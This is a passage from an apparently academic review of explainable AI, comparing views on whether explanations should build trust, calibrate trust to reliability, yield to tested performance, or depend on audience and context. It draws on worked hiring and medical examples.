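Ferrario and Loi accept that explanations could foster trust, but only under strict conditions. They think of trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. They argue that explainability fosters trust if and only if it justifies the belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads the person to monitor the system less. They illustrate the possible combinations with four physicians who use a medical AI.

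| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified belief that the AI is trustworthy** | A trained physician who has used it often and knows its typical errors | A careful physician who thinks it useful, but only under supervision |
| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who goes by colleagues' remarks or a smooth interface | A sceptic who started the job days ago and has never used it |

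Ferrario and Loi doubt that explainability can raise trust in their sense, which would require it to produce trained physicians who monitor the system little. An explanation describes how a system reached an output but doesn't measure how often its outputs are right, which developers can establish by testing. A physician who studies an explanation to decide whether to accept a diagnosis is monitoring the system, so the more she uses explanations, the less she trusts it in this sense.

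The point about monitoring depends on their definition of trust. On Mayer and colleagues' definition, a recruiter may read every chart and still trust the system. The point about reliability is more serious for Kästner and colleagues. If it is right, understanding how a system works does not justify a belief about how well it works. They can answer that "works properly" covers more than accuracy. A system might give a weak applicant a low score because of a career break. The score would match the recruiter's own judgement, and only the chart would show the recruiter that the reason was bad. Testers could also find the problem by comparing applicants with and without career breaks, but only if they thought to look for it.

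Ferrario and Loi do think explanations can be useful when the object of trust is the AI together with its user. In their example, a dermatologist disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then highlights the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's output. They are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation lowers his trust in this output but gives his patients more reason to trust him and the AI together. Ferrario and Loi conclude that for the public to trust AI, people must be able to trust at least some users not to trust it fully.

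They also explain why a patient should care about explanations even when the AI can be tested. Developers can test an AI on large amounts of data, but comparable data on how a particular physician performs with it are hard to produce, and patients would be unlikely to see them. Without such data, explainability can serve as a sign that the physician and the AI are reliable together.

An applicant might reason in the same way about a recruiter and her software. Whether he would be right depends on how she uses the explanations. Suppose the software misjudges 10 of 100 applicants, and the explanations lead her to correct four of these errors but also to overrule one correct score. The pair then makes seven errors. If she corrects the same four but overrules six correct scores, the pair makes twelve errors, two more than the software alone. Ferrario and Loi present their argument as a priori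 and call for experiments to measure how reliable such pairs are.

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023) extends their account to what happens once people trust a system. Explanations improve decisions only if people examine them critically, but trusting a system means putting aside questions about its reliability. A recruiter cannot do both at once, which is a problem if explanations are supposed to win her trust and then keep protecting applicants from errors. Kästner and colleagues' definition avoids this conflict because a system can be trustworthy to a recruiter who keeps questioning it. But they also hope that a good system will gain trust over time, and the conflict returns if she stops reading the charts as her trust grows. *Attitudinal Tensions* suggests dividing the two attitudes between different people. For instance, an auditor could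 scrutinize the explanations while the recruiter trusts the system the auditor has approved.

Philosophers have also disputed whether trust in AI needs explanations. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability may be necessary for some kinds of trust, but not for the kinds that are appropriate for AI. Ning Fan replied that unexplainable systems are not proper objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's position that people can appropriately trust such systems on a sound inductive basis, such as a long record of good results. Kästner and colleagues can agree with Baron on this point, because they claim that explanations help to justify the belief that a system works properly, without claiming that only explanations can.

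## The view that explanations should match trust to reliability

Some researchers want explanations to bring people's trust in a system into line with how reliable it is. Otherwise a recruiter might ignore a sound hiring system and lose most of its benefit, or follow a faulty one and increase the harm it does. On this view, an explanation succeeds if it lowers trust in a faulty system.

### Calibrated trust

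The idea comes from research on machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," and they describe the harm done by both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

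They distinguish three ways in which trust can fit a system. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a recruiter trusts three systems almost equally when they are right in 60, 75 and 90 per cent of cases, her resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A recruiter whose trust is highly specific would trust the system less when applicants start coming from a country it has no data on.

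A single accuracy figure could calibrate the recruiter's overall trust, but it is the same for every applicant. An explanation can make her trust more specific if it shows her which scores to doubt. Lee and See cite evidence that a small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large but constant error, and that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, which makes sense if they can work around it. In Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage experiments, however, people who knew why the aid might err relied on it more, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Knowing the cause of an error is useful only if it also helps people recognize the cases where the error occurs.

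Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better because people can understand it. Suppose a complex system misjudges 10 of 100 applicants and a recruiter can't spot any of the errors. A simple system misjudges 15, but she understands it well enough to correct 8 of those errors without overruling any correct scores. That leaves 7 errors, compared with 10 for the complex system.

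### Warranted trust

Trust can also match a system's reliability by luck. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) imagine a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, so the user may well be right to trust it. But if the developers kept the interface and ruined the model, the user would trust it just as much. Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted because, like Ferrario and Loi, they count trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They also count distrust as warranted if the system's failings cause it.

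One proposed test has three steps: measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Suppose recruiters rate their trust in the scoring system at 8 out of 10, and researchers then secretly replace the model with a much worse one. Trust falls to 7 among recruiters who see only scores and to 3 among those who also see bar charts. The charts have made trust depend more on the system's quality, although they did not raise trust in the original system. Because the test measures only change, researchers also need to check whether the level of trust matches the system's reliability. Recruiters whose trust fell from 10 to 8 would have noticed a difference but would still trust a bad system far too much.

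Like Mayer and colleagues, Jacovi and colleagues stress that people trust another party to do something specific. Jacovi's group calls this a contract, and an explanation has to be relevant to it.

Trust in a model's accuracy can be limited to certain kinds of cases. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation then shows that it does better on some kinds of cases than on others. The model is no more accurate than before, but its user can now anticipate when it will be right. As an invented example, suppose the model is right about 40 of 50 applicants with domestic diplomas and 10 of 50 with foreign ones, while the recruiter alone is right about 35 in each group. If she follows the model for domestic diplomas and her own judgement for foreign ones, she gets 75 of 100 right, compared with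 70 on her own and 50 if she always follows the model.

### Healthy distrust

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, conclude that reducing trust is the wrong remedy for overreliance. A recruiter who simply trusts the system less will ignore good advice along with bad. She needs to be able to find reasons not to rely on the system when it is wrong. Peters and Visser therefore want designers to foster "healthy distrust" alongside trust, meaning a critical attitude to the system's outputs without a general reluctance to use it. Lee and See, by contrast, define distrust as trust that falls short of what the system can do, so in their view it is always a mistake.

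The proposal depends on trust and distrust being separate attitudes. A recruiter who strongly trusted and strongly distrusted the system would use its scores every day and keep checking the charts. Ferrario and Loi's definition of trust hardly allows this combination, but Mayer and colleagues' definition does. Visser and colleagues nevertheless attribute the neglect of distrust in AI research partly to Mayer and colleagues' model, because the field inherited the model's focus on trust.

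If Peters and Visser are right, a good explanation may make a recruiter more watchful without changing her trust rating. She may even trust the system more because she can check it. A study that measured only trust would miss the change in watchfulness. Peters and Visser suggest that measuring both could help clarify the mixed results on whether explanations raise trust.

The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is limited. Peters and Visser cite an analysis of the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, in which the answers suggested two related factors instead of one scale from distrust to trust. Studies of online banking and shopping also found trust and distrust to be distinct. But answers to negatively worded questions can cluster simply because of the wording, and Peters and Visser concede that much work on the two-attitude theory repeats common sense instead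 of testing it.

Some evidence suggests that warnings make people more alert to AI errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 per cent of participants who had been warned that the AI could err later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of the others. However, the two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly. A person may also know that some advice is wrong without knowing which. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* proposes measuring visual attention to correct and incorrect outputs, because self-reports and reliance do not fully capture whether people notice errors or sense when to expect them.

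The way an organization uses a system can also justify distrust. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that better design alone should not persuade people to trust a system if they have good reason to think someone is using it against their interests. Matching trust to reliability therefore requires asking whose purposes the system reliably serves. Suppose the company's managers prefer young applicants and the software accurately predicts whom they will like. The recruiter can rely on those predictions, but a fifty-year-old applicant has good reason to distrust the software.

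### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Calibration and warrant concern attitudes, but a company also needs to know how its recruiters act on AI advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose a way to measure whether people rely on such advice appropriately.

Like the switch rate, their method compares people's decisions before and after the advice, and counts only cases in which the advice contradicts the first decision. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two is then right, which gives two measures:

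- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

Both measures equal 1 for someone who always makes the right choice. An invented example shows why both are needed. Suppose a recruiter's first judgment is wrong and the system is right in 20 cases, and the reverse is true in 10 others.

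| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (20 cases) | 10 | 16 |
| Holds firm against wrong advice (10 cases) | 8 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% |
| Correct final decisions | 18 | 20 |

The explanations raised the recruiter's correct decisions from 18 to 20, but she rejected bad advice half as often, giving up a correct judgement six times instead of twice. She also became worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations she accepted 50 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong, a gap of 30 points. With them she accepted 80 and 60 per cent, a gap of 20. The explanations mainly made her easier to persuade, which improved her accuracy because most of the advice in these cases was right. With ten cases of right advice, ten of wrong and the same acceptance rates, her correct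 decisions would have fallen from 13 to 12.

Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely on an AI appropriately only if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the 30 cases above, the recruiter would get 10 right by always keeping her first judgement and 20 by always following the system. She fails the test both with and without explanations, because she only equals the system with them and does worse than it without them. Schemmer and colleagues also allow other standards for other purposes. A company might require a minimum level of resistance to bad advice because it is accountable for every applicant its recruiters wrongly reject.

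Studies have observed this trade-off. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

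The two measures require people to commit to an answer first, which may make them cling to it or think harder than they would at work. Their behaviour in the experiment may therefore differ from their behaviour on the job.

### How inconsistently studies measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. Ten used the traditional approach, which compares only the advice with the final decision. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Two used a "dominance" approach, which measures whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

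The same behaviour can have different names under these approaches. Suppose the recruiter is wrong at first, the system is right, and she switches to its answer. Under the traditional approach, this is appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", but under the dominance approach it is "beneficial over-reliance".

The two definitions can give very different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour. Add to the worked example ten applicants about whom both the recruiter and the system are wrong, and suppose she sticks to her answer each time. Without explanations, she now ends up with the system's wrong answer in 12 of 20 cases, so the traditional approach puts her overreliance at 60 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the ten added cases, because the system did not change her mind, and get 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent. Anyone who compared two published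 rates without checking the definitions could mistake a difference in definition for a difference between two groups of people.

Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 studies, although it cannot distinguish accepting good advice from resisting bad advice. Thirteen studies measured overreliance itself, but only eight measured underreliance, the neglect of correct advice. Most studies also measured attitudes, but not the same ones. Eight measured confidence, five used a questionnaire on trust in automation, and four measured perceived trust.

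Self-reports are only a loose guide to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and seven used simulated AI. Even where two studies share a measure, their results may not apply to a recruiter with ten years' experience using a real system.

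### Whether someone who can judge the advice needs it

To accept right advice and reject wrong advice, the recruiter has to know which is which. But if she knows that "invite" is wrong, she also knows that "reject" is right, and she did not need the system. Jacovi and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that someone who is already confident of the answer does not depend on the AI, so the question of trust does not arise. They want researchers to study trust only in tasks that take considerable effort and in which a mistake would matter.

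The usual reply is that checking an answer can take less time than finding it. Suppose a job requires a bookkeeping certificate and each applicant submits 60 pages of documents, which take twenty minutes to read. The system reports that an applicant has the certificate, and its explanation refers the recruiter to page 43, where she can confirm this in half a minute. For thirty such applicants, she needs fifteen minutes instead of ten hours, and she doesn't have to trust the system's report. If page 43 turns out to be a first-aid certificate, she knows that the advice is unsupported.

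This works only when the explanation leads to evidence that settles the question. If the system reports that an applicant has no certificate, no single page can confirm it, so she has to read all sixty. A bar chart showing that short experience lowered a score also helps little. She can check how long the applicant worked, but deciding whether he would make a good clerk is as hard as before. This may be one reason why, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), studies suggest that explanations based on feature importance rarely produce appropriate reliance.

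An explanation can also teach people enough to judge the advice. Schemmer and colleagues imagine a child who has seen only big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. An AI classifies it as a dog and highlights the part of the image that led to this answer. The child could not have classified the animal alone but may now see that it has the features of a dog. Learning in this way requires some prior knowledge, and the researchers acknowledge that their own participants had little for their task of identifying fake hotel reviews, which people do only slightly better than chance.

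People have to think even an easy check is worth the effort before they will do it. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh mental effort against its benefits, and are less likely to over-rely on AI when they want to avoid sending their boss an unprofessional email than when judging the sentiment of a tweet. A recruiter with three hundred CVs to sort may skip even a half-minute check if nobody will find out whom she wrongly rejected.

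Deciding case by case whether to follow a system helps only if its errors have a pattern that people can detect. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, a user will make the fewest mistakes by always following the system if it is more accurate than she is overall, and never following it if it is less accurate. To make that choice, she needs to know how often she and the system are each right, which an explanation of a single score does not provide.

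## The view that tested performance matters more than explanation

Some researchers think users mainly need to know how often a system is right. In their view, evidence of reliability justifies trust, and an explanation of how the system works is at most a supplement. Most of their arguments come from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they could not explain.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

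Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Nobody fully understands its mechanism, but clinical testing has shown that it works.

Doctors have also acted on convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. They could have offered that theory as a plausible explanation to any patient who asked, but clinical trials eventually refuted it.

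If theories in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, trial results are better evidence than explanations. A hospital that chose a less accurate system because its doctors could follow the reasoning would miss more tumours. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on software that advises clinicians, summarizes a related argument that clinicians care more about getting usable information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it.

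### What a test measures and what an explanation adds

Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which they set aside before training it on the rest. Suppose the hiring system misjudges 100 of 1,000 held-out applicants. If future applicants resemble these, its error rate is about 10 per cent, give or take two percentage points. Developers can also have recruiters judge the same 1,000 applicants and compare the results.

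The company would need a trial to find out what happens when recruiters use the system. It could assign vacancies at random to recruiters with and without the software, then compare how well the new clerks are doing after a year. If recruiters ignored accurate scores or followed inaccurate ones, the results would reflect this.

Neither method identifies which future applicants the system will misjudge, and often an explanation of each score can't either. Under the two-feature formula from the first section, two applicants with four years' experience and English at level 3 both score 66 and get invitations. One becomes an excellent clerk, but the other can't do the work. The same accurate explanation applies to both, because the system reached the right result and the wrong one in the same way.

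In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the label. Researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which makes both the map and the classifier look good. Rudin points out that the maps could be identical even if the classifier were always wrong.

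Afroogh and colleagues describe radiologists who have found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to take a tissue sample. A good saliency map highlights the lesion they have already found, which doesn't help them decide. Afroogh and colleagues add that people tend to fill in what an explanation leaves out by assuming the model relied on whatever they would have considered important themselves. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

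Some errors do show up in explanations. In Ferrario and Loi's example, the dermatologist rejected the AI's diagnosis because the highlighted areas were far from the lesion. An explanation can reveal that a system relied on the wrong part of its input, but it is much less useful when the system used the right part and reached the wrong conclusion.

### Reliability as a ground for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the case for testing on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their version, computational reliabilism, a medical AI is reliable if its results are trustworthy most of the time. For example, if a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors can trust its doses without knowing how it arrives at them.

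The doctors still need some way of telling that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor simplification.
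- **Track record:** the program's history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- **Expert knowledge:** the judgement of people who know the field.

A recruiter could apply all four to the hiring system without seeing inside it. She could ask how it did in tests, whether the scores it gives stay much the same after small changes to the model, how it has performed at other insurers, and what experienced recruiters think of it.

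Durán and Jongsma also argue that post-hoc explanations only move the problem. The recruiter can't follow the algorithm that draws the bar charts either, so she now needs a reason to believe the charts. But Durán and Jongsma's own theory suggests that a good record can justify believing an explanation of a black box, just as it can justify believing the black box itself. Testers could measure that record by running the algorithm on models whose formulas they know and counting how often it describes them correctly.

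They do not reject transparency altogether. They suggest adding it to the indicators of reliability and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among the points that commentators questioned most.

Doctors who accept a reliable prediction may also disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first. Justified belief in a prediction is therefore necessary but not sufficient for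 acting on it, and Durán and Jongsma want doctors to keep making the decisions.

### What tests miss

A test measures a system's performance only under the conditions tested. If 20 of the 1,000 held-out applicants have foreign diplomas and the system misjudges two of them, the error rate for that group is again 10 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 32 per cent. Reliability also varies between places. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

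The choice of test cases can also make a system look better than it is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) cites an in vitro fertilization model whose developers reported an inflated performance figure because their sample included many obvious cases. Similarly, a hiring system that was right about all of 900 obviously unsuitable applicants but only 60 of 100 borderline ones would be 96 per cent accurate, although recruiters need help only with the borderline cases.

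Testing is harder in hiring than in much of medicine. A tissue sample can show whether a radiologist missed a tumour, but an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Developers may therefore count a model's score as correct when it matches managers' past decisions. If those managers were prejudiced against people with career breaks, a model that repeats the prejudice will do well on the test because of it. The employer could avoid this by giving a random sample of low-scoring applicants a trial task and judging them by their work.

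A model can also be right for reasons that won't hold elsewhere. Afroogh and colleagues mention models for predicting sepsis that detected patterns in hospital workflow, not the disease process. Such a model could fail in a hospital with different routines. This case is a problem for those who favor tested performance, but also for those who favor explanation, because the explanations that accompanied these models led physicians to rely on the models too much.

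Another medical example shows how knowing what a model has learned can help. A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. This was correct for the hospitals in the data, which sent such patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Defenders of testing can correctly reply that the network was accurate at predicting deaths under normal care and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. But someone has to notice the difference between the two tasks, and the strange effect of asthma is an obvious clue.

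### What the applicant is owed

If the company tells the rejected applicant that its system is right about 90 per cent of applicants, he still doesn't know whether it was right about him. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* lists moral reasons for giving explanations to people in his position: they may want to contest an unfair decision, seek redress, or give informed consent to an AI-driven process. These reasons would hold even if explanations never made a recruiter more accurate.

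Durán and Jongsma reply that a doctor has to explain to the patient what the recommended treatments involve, not how the algorithm ranked them. They add that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully understanding how the scanners work. A recruiter could likewise justify a rejection by referring to the CV, but if she simply followed the score, reasons she finds in the CV afterwards are not the reasons for her decision.

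An explanation of the model may not give the applicant what he wants either. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the question "why did the system deny me credit", which is about the model, from "why am I not credit-worthy", which is about the world. If the applicant learns that a third year's experience would have earned him an invitation, he has an answer to the first kind of question, but he still doesn't know whether that year would make him a better clerk.

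The company also chooses which explanation to give. In one of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less money. It deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man. The bank's explanation is true, but she can't tell what it leaves out. A tester could find this out by resubmitting her application with only the gender changed. People affected by a system therefore have reason to want both independent tests and explanations.

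### Models that are interpretable from the start

Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for trust, but she doesn't think good test results justify using black boxes. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to build models that are interpretable by design.

Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and users don't know which cases those are. She concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Her claim about the black box is too strong, since a model may have an excellent test record even if the explanation of it is poor. Still, an interpretable model avoids the problem of inaccurate explanations.

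Training normally looks for the model with the smallest error. Rudin, Chen and colleagues describe a method that also penalizes models for being hard to interpret, and picks the one with the lowest value of

average error + C × interpretability penalty.

The developer chooses C, which determines how much accuracy she would give up for a more interpretable model. Suppose a model's score is its error rate plus C times its number of features, and lower is better. One hiring model uses 2 features and misjudges 12 per cent of applicants, while another uses 30 and misjudges 10 per cent. With C at 0.001, the small model has the lower score, 0.122 against 0.130. With C at 0.0005, the large one does, 0.115 against 0.121. Developers can also impose strict limits, such as a maximum number of features.

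According to Rudin, developers often don't have to give up any accuracy to use an interpretable model. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information, but a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts new arrests equally well. The long questionnaire also makes typing errors more likely. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

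Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent when run on the same data. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. Rudin and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that many problems have a large set of almost equally accurate models, and that the larger the set, the more likely it is to include an interpretable one.

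The evidence is strongest for data in tables, where each column means something by itself, such as years of experience or final grade. Rudin and colleagues concede that neural networks have the advantage for images, sound and text. They argue that developers can make these networks interpretable without losing accuracy. But a network that shows which earlier images it compared with a new one is much harder to check than three rules. A system that reads the full text of a CV would be closer to such a network.

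Interpretable models also face a commercial obstacle, because a vendor can charge for every score from a secret model but can hardly charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin sees no way around this except through policy. But she and her colleagues consider interpretability probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, and where people can check or correct the output afterwards.

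Rudin and colleagues write that interpretable models permit "a decision of trust, rather than trust itself", and may lead to distrust as well as trust. For example, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were transparent, they could see the omission and decide how much to rely on its prediction.

An interpretable model may do more good than a somewhat more accurate black box if people are more willing to use it. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that favouring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors alone misdiagnose 15 of 100 patients, a black box 5 and an interpretable model 8. If doctors follow the black box for only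 half of their patients, chosen at random, they make 10 errors on average. If they follow the interpretable model for everyone, they make 8. The conclusion depends on how much more doctors use the interpretable model, and they will not always use it more, because being able to interpret a model can also lead them to distrust it.

### Critiques from 2025 and 2026

Afroogh and 48 co-authors, from universities and companies including IBM, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, want to replace the practice of explaining black-box models to users after the fact. They exempt models that are interpretable by design and accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

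Their most ambitious argument is a dilemma about post-hoc explanations that use a second, simpler model. If the second model matches the first completely, the first is no longer a black box and nobody needs the second. If it doesn't match, people need a third model to explain how the two differ, and so on without end. The regress doesn't follow, because testers can measure where two models disagree without building a third. A partial description can also be useful, as a street map is. Even so, an explanation simple enough for a busy recruiter will omit much of what a complex model does, and she may not realize how much.

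Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in the relevant field check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it for use. Patients already rely on professionals in this way without understanding pharmacology. For systems in which several AI agents call on each other and on outside tools in no fixed order, the proposal includes tamper-resistant records of what each agent did. These records would help an auditor understand what happened, so they are explanations in the broad sense, though not the kind a recruiter reads beside a score.

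Others draw narrower conclusions. Martens and colleagues warn that bad explanations can cause wrong decisions, breaches of privacy and manipulation, but they still consider explanations potentially vital and want researchers to improve them. Blackman reviewed the arguments about medical AI and found a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends the field against its medical critics.

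Truong and colleagues give a different reason for relying on performance, which is that explaining may get harder as systems gain more of the knowledge that makes them useful. Their model treats explanation as a search for shared concepts. With nine shared concepts, an explainer that knows 1,000 concepts needs 100 attempts on average, ten times as many as one that knows 100. This assumes that the shared knowledge stays the same while the system's knowledge grows.

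Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who merely accepts an answer can't adapt it to a new case or pass on the reasoning. Since people may have to trust anyway, they recommend independent verification and track records in specific fields, and compare this to how people came to trust calculators. Anyone can check a calculator's answer by hand, but an employer that wants a comparable record for its hiring system has to find out how some of the people the system would have rejected perform.

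## The view that the explanation required depends on the person and the situation

The insurance company could write into its contract with the vendor that "the system shall be explainable". The vendor might then hand over the program code and the model's weights. Another developer could learn something from these, but the recruiter and the rejected applicant could not, and the contract doesn't specify whether they must be able to. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, observe that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. They work in requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that determines and records what a system has to do. If they are right, nobody can say in general whether an explanation should raise trust, justify it or expose errors, because people need explanations for different purposes.

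### A definition with blanks to fill in

Köhl and colleagues define explainability in two steps:

- A system S is explainable if and only if some means M can produce, in a context C, an explanation E of a subject X, in a respect Y, for a target group G.
- E is such an explanation only if any representative member of G who takes it in, in context C, comes to understand X in respect Y.

For the rejected applicant, S is the scoring system and X is his score of 54. Y is whatever in his CV kept the score below 60, G is rejected applicants, and C is an email that he reads at home with nobody to ask. M could be a program that searches for counterfactuals, or a member of staff who looks up the result and writes to him. In *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, Bohlender and Köhl (2019) also count engineers who write a manual as M. They call a system self-explainable if it produces explanations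 itself.

One of their examples shows why the target group matters. A navigation system directs a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer can find the reason in the log of traffic messages, but an average driver needs a symbol on the map. A spoken explanation would be useless to a deaf driver.

The definition sets a high standard because the group has to understand the information, not just have access to it. Bohlender and Köhl stress that merely feeling that one understands doesn't count. The word "representative" is the weak point, because whoever describes the group decides what is typical of it. A representative member has the group's typical knowledge and abilities, so the symbol can still qualify even if one driver can't read maps. But if the company assumes the typical applicant reads fluently, an explanation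 that a fifth of applicants can't understand can also meet the definition. The company could avoid this by treating those applicants as a separate target group.

### A goal, and a separate explaining system

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares this definition with three others and combines them into one that includes the goal of the explanation. The same applicant with the same score needs different information depending on his goal. If he wants to apply again, he needs to know that a third year of experience would have been enough. If he wants to contest the decision, he needs to know whether the system counted something it should have ignored, such as a career break.

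They also distinguish the explaining system from the system it explains. In their example, Bob orders coffee from a smart machine, gets none and gives up. Later he learns from an app on his phone that the machine was cleaning itself. The app and the machine have different contexts, and the explanation comes after the event, though in other cases it could come before or during it. The distinction also matters in hiring. If an applicant asks for reasons three weeks after his rejection and the vendor has since updated the model, an explanation of the current model may give him reasons that played no part in his score. A good requirement would therefore oblige the vendor to keep the old version.

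Leue and colleagues relax the standard by requiring an explanation only to contribute to understanding, since a single piece of information rarely clears everything up. But their final definition also tightens it, because the information must be provably correct and its contribution measurable. Provable correctness may be realistic for a coffee machine that engineers built from a specification, but not for a black box that learned from thousands of CVs, where a bar chart can only approximate what the model does. Taken literally, the definition implies that such a chart is not an explanation. Because even a very small contribution can be measurable, a requirement still has to state how much understanding is enough.

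### From a method to a satisfied person

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, describe how explanations are supposed to work as a chain:

explainability approach → information → understanding → satisfaction of what a stakeholder wants.

The approach is the explanation method, such as feature attribution. It produces information, for instance a chart showing that an applicant lost twelve points for short experience. From this and similar charts, the recruiter comes to understand how the system treats experience. This understanding helps her know when to overrule a score, which is what she wants.

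Context affects the last two steps. A recruiter in a hurry will understand less from the same chart. How much she needs to understand depends on what is at stake, such as money, someone's rights or a working relationship. People are also more likely to ask for reasons when a decision goes against them. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations affected how fair people found a result only when the result violated their expectations.

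The chain can help a company find out why an explanation failed. If recruiters with charts still can't decide which scores to overrule, the company can ask them to predict the model's scores for new CVs. If they predict badly, they may need different charts or more time to read them. If they predict well, they understand the model but lack something else, perhaps its error rates.

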